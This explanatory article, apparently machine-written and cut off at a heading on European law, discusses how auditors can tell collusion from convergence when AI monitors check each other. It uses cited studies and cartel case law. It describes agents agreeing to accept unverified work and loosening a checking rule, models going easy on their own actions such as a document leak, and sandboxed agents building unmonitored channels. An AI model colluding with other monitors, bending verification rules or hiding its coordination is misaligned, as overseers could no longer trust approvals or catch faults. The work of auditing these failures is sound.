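# Telling collusion from convergence when AI systems monitor each other

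## What it means for AI monitors to collude or to converge

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the work or conduct of another AI system. Most are language models that read a code change, an agent's log or a proposed action and return a verdict or a risk score. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that people find it harder to supervise language models at scale as the models improve, and that developers hope other models can do the job. An auditor is an outside person or body that tests whether monitors work. When two monitors let the same fault through, the auditor has to work out whether they coordinated or are just alike. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems for collusion is telling coordination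 from correlation.

Suppose an auditor plants a fault in each of 1,000 items of work and sends every item to two monitors. Each monitor misses 100 faults, and 60 of those are missed by both. If their errors were independent, the probability that both miss a given fault would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so they would share about 10 misses. Luck typically moves a count like this by about three in either direction, which is too little to explain 60. This shows only that the errors are not independent.

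### Three explanations of the 60 shared misses

The most ordinary explanation is a common cause. Both monitors may have learned from similar text, or some faults may be harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults are of a subtle kind, such as an error that appears only when two processes run at once. Each monitor misses 77 percent of those and 2.5 percent of the other 900. Each then misses about 100 faults in all, and they share about 60 of them (0.77² × 100 plus 0.025² × 900). Yet within each kind of fault, one monitor's errors are unrelated to the other's. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that the errors are unrelated once the known features of each case are taken into account. Convergence is similar behaviour that comes from shared training, data, task or incentives, without the systems adjusting to one another. Real monitors could converge in this way, since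 Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

In tacit coordination, each monitor acts on its prediction of what the other will do, without the two communicating. For example, an operator might score two monitors on how often they agree, because every disagreement takes an hour of human review. A monitor that is uncertain about an item then scores best by giving the verdict it predicts the other will give. If each predicts that the other will pass anything without a glaring fault, both pass the doubtful items, including some that either would have flagged alone.

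Agents can coordinate without communicating if they share a sense of the obvious choice. When people try to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, they tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on such problems and found that they often coordinate as well as people do or better, but fail where the obvious choice depends on subtle cultural knowledge.

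*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates convergence from tacit coordination. The experiment put 12 open questions, such as "name a city", to 16 language models and 301 people. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one.

| Pairing | No incentive to match or differ | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
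|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% agree | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Agreement without any incentive is convergence, and the change in agreement when the incentive changes is tacit coordination. For copies of one model, rewarding matching added only 14 points to a baseline of 58 percent, so an outsider who saw only the resulting 72 percent would greatly overestimate the role of coordination. The averages also hide differences between models. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92 or 93 percent of the time under all three conditions, while Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when matching was rewarded (79 percent) than when it was not (89 percent). Naming cities is very different from reviewing code, so the percentages probably do not carry over to monitors, but monitors can be tested the same way, by changing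 the incentive and checking whether their similarity changes.

The remaining explanation is agreement, in which one party communicates a commitment and the other accepts it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of agents that each check a piece of Python code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message holds 200, so an agent that follows the rule must reject, but the reward usually favours accepting. In one Gemini pair, an agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", and both accepted. Acceptance began with an explicit agreement like this in nine of the 45 pairs studied. In the other 36, it began without one, as agents relaxed the rule for themselves. One Gemini agent, in a private note, praised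 itself for adapting to the message limit instead of "dogmatically rejecting" its partner's work.

From here on, collusion means coordinated conduct against the overseer's aims, whether the coordination is agreed or tacit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also counts both explicit and tacit forms, but makes secrecy part of the definition. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, require communication, but count watching what other agents have done as communication. Cahyono applies the word to any episode in which both agents accept. That is broader than the definition above, because it includes convergence, where two agents each bend the rule in pursuit of the same reward without regard to one another.

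### Which arrangements allow which explanation

Much depends on how the operator has wired the monitors together.

Models often review each other's work or their own. When a reviewer misses a flaw, the obvious explanation is a blind spot it shares with the writer, but a model reviewing its own work may also be lenient without colluding. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or in one where the model appeared to have just taken the action itself. The models were more lenient towards what looked like their own work. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. One measure of a monitor's skill is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random good case above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When models reviewed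 their own code, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single turn. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this leniency has the same roots as deliberate collusion between monitors, but they note that the consequences look similar. Collusion is also possible in these reviews. A reviewer could tacitly coordinate with the writer by recognising a copy of itself and holding back, or the two could reach an agreement through messages in the work itself, such as a code comment.

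Convergence is strongest when an operator runs several copies of one model side by side. Two copies that receive the same prompt and use no randomness give identical answers, so they would share all 100 misses rather than 60. Copies are also well suited to tacit coordination, because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. Copies that work in isolation cannot explicitly agree on a plan, because they have no way to communicate.

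A panel of different models, the standard remedy for shared blind spots, is weaker than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only as much information as two to two and a half independent votes. Convergence therefore persists even when the models come from different suppliers. Tacit coordination appears to persist as well, judging by the rise from 37 to 53 percent between different models in the table above.

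When agents review each other's work over many rounds and remember past rounds, all three explanations remain possible. *PROVE* (2026) studies this kind of set-up, in which two agents exchange messages for five rounds, pass verdicts on each other, see the reward, and write private notes that they carry into later episodes. Because both agents run on the same trained model, they share blind spots, and they also have the means to strike a deal.

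An auditor should be slow to rule out agreement just because the design gives the systems no channel for communicating. Rose and colleagues cite a recent security incident in which agents confined to separate sandboxes exploited a flaw in a package manager, built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties.

### What counts as evidence of collusion

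An observation supports collusion only so far as it is likelier under collusion than under convergence. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the monitors colluded) ÷ P(observation, if they converged)

A likelihood ratio of 1 favors neither collusion nor convergence, however striking the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* notes that the absolute size of the two probabilities is irrelevant. Any particular set of 60 shared misses is very improbable under either explanation, so its improbability is not evidence for one over the other.

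Where the 60 shared misses fall can help distinguish convergence from some forms of collusion. With the numbers used earlier, about 99 percent of shared misses should be among the 100 subtle faults if the monitors converged. If they had instead agreed to pass certain items regardless of difficulty, only about 10 percent of those items would be subtle ones. Each shared miss on a subtle fault therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one tenth for collusion relative to convergence, which is evidence against that kind of deal. If the monitors had deliberately chosen hard items as cover, the ratio would move back towards 1, and the locations of the misses would do little to distinguish collusion from convergence.

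The classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, rejects the likelihood ratio as the definition of evidence but has its own reason to use it. Neyman and Pearson proved, in a theorem that Rose and colleagues build on, that among tests with the same false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases flagged), the one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest guilty cases.

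The theorem holds when each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities, which neither collusion nor convergence does. Convergence, for example, predicts 10 shared misses if all faults are equally hard and the monitors have nothing else in common, but 60 if a tenth of the faults are subtle. Rose and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by taking the best-fitting version of each hypothesis, or by averaging over versions of collusion, and they note that neither method is guaranteed to be the best. An auditor therefore needs to estimate the denominator by measuring how alike the monitors are when they have no reason or opportunity to coordinate. To reach a verdict, the auditor also needs to know how common collusion is to begin with.

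### What hangs on the answer

Collusion and convergence call for different remedies. When monitors agree because of a common cause, the natural step is to use different models, but this helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their seed, and still averaged 0.24 between different models.

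Bringing in new models may do even less against behavior that agents have learned together. When Cahyono replaced one agent in an accepting pair with a different model and left the reward in place, mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Changing the incentive alone also did little. After being told that the reward had stopped, pairs still accepted unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Clearing both agents' memory at that point reduced the figure to zero in all three models. Letting the channel carry complete logs worked nearly as well, because the agents read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of planted faulty work. These results come from one game and from pairs that had started accepting each other's work early, so they may overstate how hard the habit is to break. They still make a single remedy seem unlikely. For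 example, clearing the memory of two monitors would not remove a blind spot they share.

Retraining is the most expensive option. *PROVE* computes its training reward from recorded episodes using fixed rules, with no language model as judge, so retraining this way at least does not depend on another monitor.

Mistakes in either direction cause harm. An auditor who wrongly finds collusion may discard two useful monitors and replace them with others that have the same weakness. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties on coordination can make agents so cautious that they stop cooperating where cooperation is wanted. An auditor who misses real collusion lets faulty work pass with two approvals, and the second approval makes everyone who relies on that work more confident than they should be.

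### Why the tests come from cartel cases

Competition law has faced this problem for decades. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011) explain in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* that a firm acting alone may ordinarily charge as much as it likes, while executives who agree on a price with their rivals may go to prison. Courts have therefore had to work out from circumstantial evidence whether firms reached the same price independently or together. The law has its own definition of agreement, but the evidence problem is the same, and economists have developed statistical tests and simulated markets to study it.

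The analogy is weakest for the monitors themselves. Unlike a firm, a monitor has no profits that could suggest a motive to an investigator and no legal personality that would let a court fine it. Rose and colleagues doubt that language models have coherent preferences, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) observes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. A monitor's identity is also unstable because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can alter a sanctioned model by one percent and deploy it again under a new name.

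## How often AI models fail together without coordinating

Unlike a cartel investigator, an auditor of AI monitors can run them separately, with no channel between them and no reward for matching, and count how often they still fail together. Researchers have run similar tests on a large scale, mostly with models that answer exam questions or grade text. They found so much overlap that two monitors sharing 60 of their 100 misses would not look unusual.

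### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Raw agreement overstates how alike two monitors are, because accurate monitors agree mostly by both being right. If two monitors each catch 90 percent of planted faults and their errors are unrelated, they still give the same verdict on 82 percent of items (0.9 × 0.9 for joint catches plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint misses). Goel and colleagues start from error consistency, a measure that counts only the agreement above that level, as a share of the room left:

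error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the 1,000-item audit, the monitors both miss 60 faults and both catch 860, so they agree on 92 percent of items. Their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

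Error consistency has two weaknesses. It counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. It also ignores confidence, so a monitor that is 51 percent sure of a fault and one that is 49 percent sure are treated as disagreeing. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects both. For each item, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible answer and adds the products. If one monitor puts 90 percent on "faulty" and the other 60 percent, their agreement on that item is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. To calculate expected agreement, CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. With only two possible verdicts and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so the two monitors score 0.56 on both.

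When two monitors are equally accurate, as here, this score equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, so an auditor can compare it with published figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges, which varied in model family and prompt, to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.39 and reached 0.60 for the most similar pair. A score of 0.56 is therefore about what two monitors from one family might show without colluding, but it looks high for monitors from different families. These figures are only rough guides because the correlation depends on the mix of items. An auditor needs a baseline from the same items that the monitors will face.

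The same studies use correlation to calculate how many independent votes a group of judges is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges, with an average correlation of 0.36, count as about 2.6. Two monitors with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.3, so the second approval adds about 0.3 of a vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* notes that the discount also applies to unanimous votes, because correct votes are as correlated as wrong ones.

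Unanimous failure is not in itself a sign of collusion. All nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction between two sentences where there was none. A shared bias of that kind is easy to recognise by reading the items.

### Errors shared across companies

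Buying monitors from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

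On the HuggingFace data, two models' wrong answers matched more often if the models had the same developer (by about 7 percentage points) or the same base architecture (by about 8). The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. An undisclosed common origin is a likelier explanation than chance, and far likelier than collusion on a multiple-choice exam.

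This measure is useful to an auditor only if the monitors return more than a pass/fail verdict. With only that verdict, two monitors that both miss a fault always make the same mistake. If each monitor must also name the faulty line or grade the fault's severity, they can be wrong in different ways. Matching mistakes are then informative, and the auditor can compare how often they occur in different pairs of monitors.

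Goel and colleagues also found that models become more similar as they become more capable, so any baseline goes out of date. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but they did not establish the cause. If it has continued, a figure from their 2025 data would be too low for today's models, and an auditor who relied on it would be too quick to infer collusion.

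AI judges with fundamentally different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five made the same 5,003 judgments on essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch then selected each decision model's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. On these items, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, and the same wrong answer as the Decider in 86.5 percent.

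Independent errors would have given 50.3 and 47.9 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch based these figures on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade on other items with the same criterion and the same human grade. The comparison therefore accounts for general tendencies, such as grading grammar too harshly. More expensive language models repeated the errors nearly as often.

The data cannot separate the possible causes. The models may have erred together because of shared training material, since the Decider learned partly from examples labelled by a close relative of one of the language models. The human raters may also have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models. Some of the errors may not be errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors on panels with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Planted faults avoid this last problem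 because the auditor knows the right answer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports still higher correlations, though the measure inflates them. Spiro asked three models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions already resolved on the forecasting site Metaculus. Between pairs of models, the errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. About 27 percent of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, but excluding those questions hardly changed the average correlation.

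The problem is that Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An event that surprises everyone therefore gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 30 percent chance of happening, and their forecasts are off from that figure by about 10 points, independently of each other. Their errors by Spiro's definition would still correlate at about 0.95, because almost all the variation comes from the outcomes.

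The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore do not show how much the models' own mistakes overlap. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault. An auditor could make the same mistake by scoring monitors on whether an approved change later caused an outage, since outages are partly bad luck.

### Leniency that looks like favouritism

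An auditor may also notice that a monitor is easier on some systems than on others. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably good itself. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right on 71 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41).

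Shared errors are enough to produce this, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. On both leaderboards' questions, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes could not recognise. A monitor may therefore pass more faults from related models than from unrelated ones without colluding with them.

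Khullar and colleagues measured a separate effect, the leniency of models towards their own work. They compared ratings of the same action, so a shared blind spot cannot explain why the ratings differed. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it appeared to have just leaked them itself. Reversals like this were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the leniency.

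The leniency was strongest when models rated work they had actually just produced, and much weaker or absent when the work came from another model or a person. Planted faults usually come from another model or a person, so a baseline built on them would make innocent monitors look stricter than they are in practice. An auditor might then mistake their ordinary leniency in live use for collusion. Khullar and colleagues doubt that collusion causes the leniency, and take it as a sign that weaker systems with no secret aims can cause some of the same problems as monitors that scheme.

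### Allowing for hard items

Error consistency adjusts for how accurate the monitors are but not for how hard each item is. As the earlier example showed, a mix of 100 subtle faults and 900 ordinary ones can by itself produce 60 shared misses if each monitor misses 77 percent of the subtle faults. An auditor can check for this by computing the expected overlap within each kind of fault. The table gives these figures for that case and for one in which the monitors' misses are more evenly spread.

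| | Misses per monitor | Shared misses if errors are independent within each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: 100 subtle faults | 77 | 59 |
| Case A: 900 ordinary faults | 23 | 1 |
| Case B: 100 subtle faults | 50 | 25 |
| Case B: 900 ordinary faults | 50 | 3 |

In both cases each monitor misses 100 faults. Suppose the auditor counts 60 shared misses in each case. Difficulty explains all 60 in case A but only 28 in case B, and luck cannot plausibly account for the other 32. Those could come from coordination, or from a feature the auditor has not recorded that makes certain items hard.

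*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows how much question difficulty can matter in real data. It fitted statistical models to the answers of 72 language models on questions from 57 subjects, first assuming that all questions were equally hard and then allowing each question its own difficulty. The second version left much less unexplained correlation between the language models, and the correlation for some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that difficulty does little to explain why similarity rises with capability. Difficulty can account for much of the overlap at any given time without explaining why the overlap grows.

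The auditor has to judge an item's difficulty without relying on the two monitors' own verdicts. If "hard" means that both monitors missed the item, the auditor will attribute every shared miss to difficulty, even one caused by collusion. Using only models closely related to the monitors causes a milder version of this problem, because a blind spot they all share would count as difficulty. Human reviewers or a broad set of unrelated models are safer judges.

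Running the same questions many times allows a stricter test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) collected repeated numerical estimates from 15 models. The average correlation between two models' errors on the same questions was about 0.65 once a few extreme questions no longer dominated the result. But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost purely by chance. The correlation between two such answers was between −0.010 and +0.032 after adjusting for the question and the batch of runs.

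The same logic should apply to two monitors. If they work in isolation, the run-to-run variation in their verdicts on one item should be unrelated, however hard the item is. If monitor A tends to pass an item in the same runs as monitor B, something links them within the run. The link could be a message or an ordinary feature of the setup. In the estimation study, one model's repeated answers appeared to correlate at up to 0.65 until the analysis accounted for batches, some of which had used different versions of the prompt. The test also misses any arrangement that depends only on the item, such as an understanding to pass everything from a certain author.

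*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a mathematical account of one reason the same items can be hard for every monitor. Suppose one training example in 1,000, on average, shows a certain kind of fault. A training set of 1,000 examples then has a 37 percent chance of containing none. If it contains none, every monitor trained on it may miss the fault, because nothing in the data distinguishes it. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed does not help, but a training set three times as large would have only a 5 percent chance of lacking the fault.

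In other cases, the training data contain the necessary information, but a model fails because of randomness in training. Cohen and colleagues show that training with new random seeds can help in these cases. They studied simple classifiers rather than language models, but their results suggest a way to investigate an unexplained overlap in failures. If the shared misses are concentrated in kinds of fault that are rare in the training data, convergence becomes the more likely explanation.

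### What remains after the visible features are gone

Even a thorough correction can leave some correlation between systems that are not colluding. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models bid in a simulated auction. They ran 60 agents, made from 20 models by 19 developers with three prompts each, for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). They removed the part of each agent's bids that six visible features of the orders on sale could predict, then compared what was left.

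At a temperature of 0.3, two deployments of the same model still correlated at +0.053 after the fuller correction, while deployments of different models correlated at +0.0001. With a cruder correction that used only two of the features, the figures were +0.110 and +0.023, so part of that correlation came from shared responses to features the cruder correction left out. The agents exchanged no messages, so an auditor should expect a small correlation between copies of one model to remain after every correction, even when they don't communicate.

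The result is less certain than the single figure makes it seem. Under the strictest correction, the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero only at a temperature of 0.3, and the averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to +0.17. The correlation did tend to fall as temperature rose, so temperature is worth recording in any audit.

Different models' bids were almost uncorrelated here, but their results were strongly correlated in Spiro's forecasts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the task, because forecasting questions have a true answer that all competent models approach and bids do not. Spiro's definition of error must also explain part of the difference. Monitoring has right answers too, so different monitors will probably overlap more than different bidders do.

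Xu and colleagues also show that tests that examine one agent at a time, including regret audits of a single agent's record, can miss coordination. The alternative is to compare agents in pairs, as cartel screens often do, and flag pairs whose unexplained behaviour is too similar. To find out how much similarity should raise a flag, Xu and colleagues studied a real auction on the Ethereum blockchain, in which specialised bidders called builders compete for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. Their data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

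Many pairs of builders with no known collusion were highly correlated. To keep its false-alarm rate at 5 percent, a screen must set its threshold above the correlation of 95 percent of such pairs, so it misses collusion that produces a weaker correlation. After Xu and colleagues removed pairs that belonged to the same operator, the threshold was +0.81. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that tended to bid at the same moments, assuming without proof that such pairs share infrastructure.

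More data does not lower this floor, because extra rounds make the estimate for each pair more precise without making innocent pairs less alike. Among 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, using thirty times as many rounds cut the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.153 to 0.028, but the 95th percentile across pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

Monitors face the same limit. If innocent pairs can reach 0.60, as one pair did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a screen with few false alarms needs a threshold close to that level. A score of 0.56 would then be borderline at best, whether the auditor had tested 1,000 items or 100,000. Auditors can lower the threshold by comparing similar pairs, for instance by first adjusting for item difficulty and then judging two monitors from the same family only against other same-family pairs.

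Xu and colleagues study an auction in which one operator may lawfully bid under several identities. These identities leave the same statistical trace as a conspiracy, so the researchers propose that regulators stop trying to tell the two apart and instead count the independent decision-makers in a market. Regulators would group identities that share an operator, then recompute how concentrated the market is.

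The Herfindahl index, the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. When Xu and colleagues grouped 40 bidding identities into 23 operators, the index rose from 0.066 to 0.228. Before the grouping, the market looked as competitive as one with 15 equal bidders; afterward, it looked closer to one with four or five. These figures come from a single day, and the grouping depends on labels that Xu and colleagues could not check against a third source.

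Shared failures are easier to count among monitors, because an operator normally knows which model is behind each one and can apply the formula for independent votes. The operator can then work out how much assurance two approvals provide, which is often what matters in practice. But the count doesn't replace an investigation, because collusion and a shared blind spot require different remedies.

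### Matching by habit or on purpose

Xu and colleagues' bidders had no reason to match. Aharon and colleagues gave models such a reason, and their results allow a rough split between convergence and tacit coordination. They reused multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as a choice between five times of the week or between five places in North America. Each question came with three instructions: pick any option, guess what an unseen partner will pick, or choose so as to match the partner. The score compares how often two players match with how often random choices would, so 1 means no better than random and 2 means twice as often. The averages for the Amsterdam questions were:

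| | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |

People matched hardly more often than chance when they were just picking an answer, and most of their agreement appeared only when they tried to match. The models already agreed when they had no partner to think about. For the Llama models, about four fifths of the above-chance matching under the third instruction was present under the first, and the share was about the same for Qwen. Results on the Nottingham questions were similar. Most of what looks like coordination between these models is therefore convergence, and a modest amount is tacit coordination.

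The models often chose the first option on the list and explained in their written reasoning that another language model would probably do the same. On the question about places, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. The choice alone doesn't show whether a model picked the first option out of habit, which is convergence, or because it expected its partner to pick it, which is tacit coordination. Shuffling the list separately for each model would disrupt both.

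Changing the instruction helps distinguish tacit coordination from convergence, as changing the reward did in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. A rise in agreement points to tacit coordination, but the absence of a rise is weaker evidence against it, because models can evidently try to anticipate each other and still agree less than they would by habit. The Llama models matched less often when they tried to guess a partner's choice (1.79) than when they simply picked (2.02).

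## Where competition law draws the line between agreement and parallel conduct

In competition law, parallel conduct means that rivals act alike, whatever the reason. The term covers both convergence and tacit coordination, and neither is illegal by itself under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and courts read those words as requiring an agreement. An auditor of AI monitors would object to tacit coordination even without an agreement, because two monitors that coordinate to pass doubtful work defeat the purpose of having two. Auditors can still learn a good deal from how courts infer unwritten agreements.

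### How much proof American courts require

Rivals can agree without talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas sent eight film distributors letters that each named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they withhold their best films from later-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents for an evening ticket or showed the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the demands, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the others had the same proposal and risked losing business if it complied alone, and compliance was a sharp break with past practice. The Court held that knowing "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and going along with it was enough to establish a conspiracy.

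A jury may infer agreement from parallel conduct, but does not have to. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore asked one distributor after another for newly released films, and all of them refused. Each had its own reason to refuse, since it would earn more from a downtown cinema. The jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court rejected the cinema's argument that the uniform refusals entitled it to win without a jury's decision.

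How much an accuser must show depends on the stage of the case. A judge first reads the complaint and, assuming the alleged facts are true, decides whether the case may proceed. If it may, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, a process called discovery. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the accuser on the evidence gathered. If so, the case goes to trial.

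In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), Justice Souter wrote for the Supreme Court that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, but need not show that it is probable. Customers had alleged that four regional telephone companies conspired to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of each other's territories. Under the Court's rule, a complaint that describes parallel conduct and merely asserts a conspiracy is not enough, partly because the cost of discovery can push defendants into settling weak claims. Both sides accepted that parallel conduct would be enough to suggest an agreement if several rivals made complex and unprecedented pricing changes at the very same time for no other visible reason.

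After discovery, a plausible claim is no longer enough. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss to drive them out of the market and raise prices later. The Supreme Court held that to survive summary judgment, a plaintiff's evidence must tend to rule out independent action. It also doubted that anyone would accept years of certain losses for an uncertain reward, and it required stronger evidence where the alleged plot makes little economic sense.

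The same test applies to a jury's verdict. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the herbicide maker Monsanto had dropped a discount distributor after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove an agreement, because manufacturers routinely hear such complaints and may have their own reasons to act. The distributor still won, because there was also evidence that Monsanto had pressed other price-cutters to hold to its suggested prices and that at least one had given in.

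In the terms used earlier, evidence that tends to exclude independent action has a likelihood ratio clearly above 1, though courts have never quantified this ratio. Under *Matsushita*, plaintiffs must offer stronger evidence when the alleged conspiracy is implausible, which corresponds to starting from a low prior probability of collusion.

### Text messages at 20 cents

One case survived a motion to dismiss but failed at summary judgment. Between 2005 and late 2008, four wireless carriers that sold 90 percent of American text messaging raised the price of a single text from about 5 cents, in most cases, to 20 cents, although their costs were falling. Their executives met through a trade association, and one of them told its president that "we all try not to surprise each other". In 2010 a federal appeals court let the complaint go forward. During three years of discovery, the customers'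 lawyers found an email in which a T-Mobile employee called the latest increase "colusive" (misspelled), and learned that he had asked a colleague to delete several messages from the same exchange.

The customers still lost at summary judgment. Judge Richard Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, found an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence. The employee had written earlier that rivals were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow", which he would be unlikely to say if the carriers had a binding deal. At least one of the emails he deleted had criticised his superiors, which gave him another reason to delete it. The carriers had moved their prices in ten separate steps, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint. The price increases came long after the association's meetings.

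The carriers also had little motive to conspire. Heavy users were switching to monthly bundles, and the remaining pay-per-message customers sent so few texts that they would hardly notice a few extra cents. Each carrier could expect to profit from an increase without any promise from the others, while a conspiracy would have brought legal risk in a small and shrinking part of the business. Posner concluded that the evidence was "equally consistent with independent parallel behavior", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, even though the facts had looked suspicious when the complaint listed them together.

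### Concerted practices in Europe

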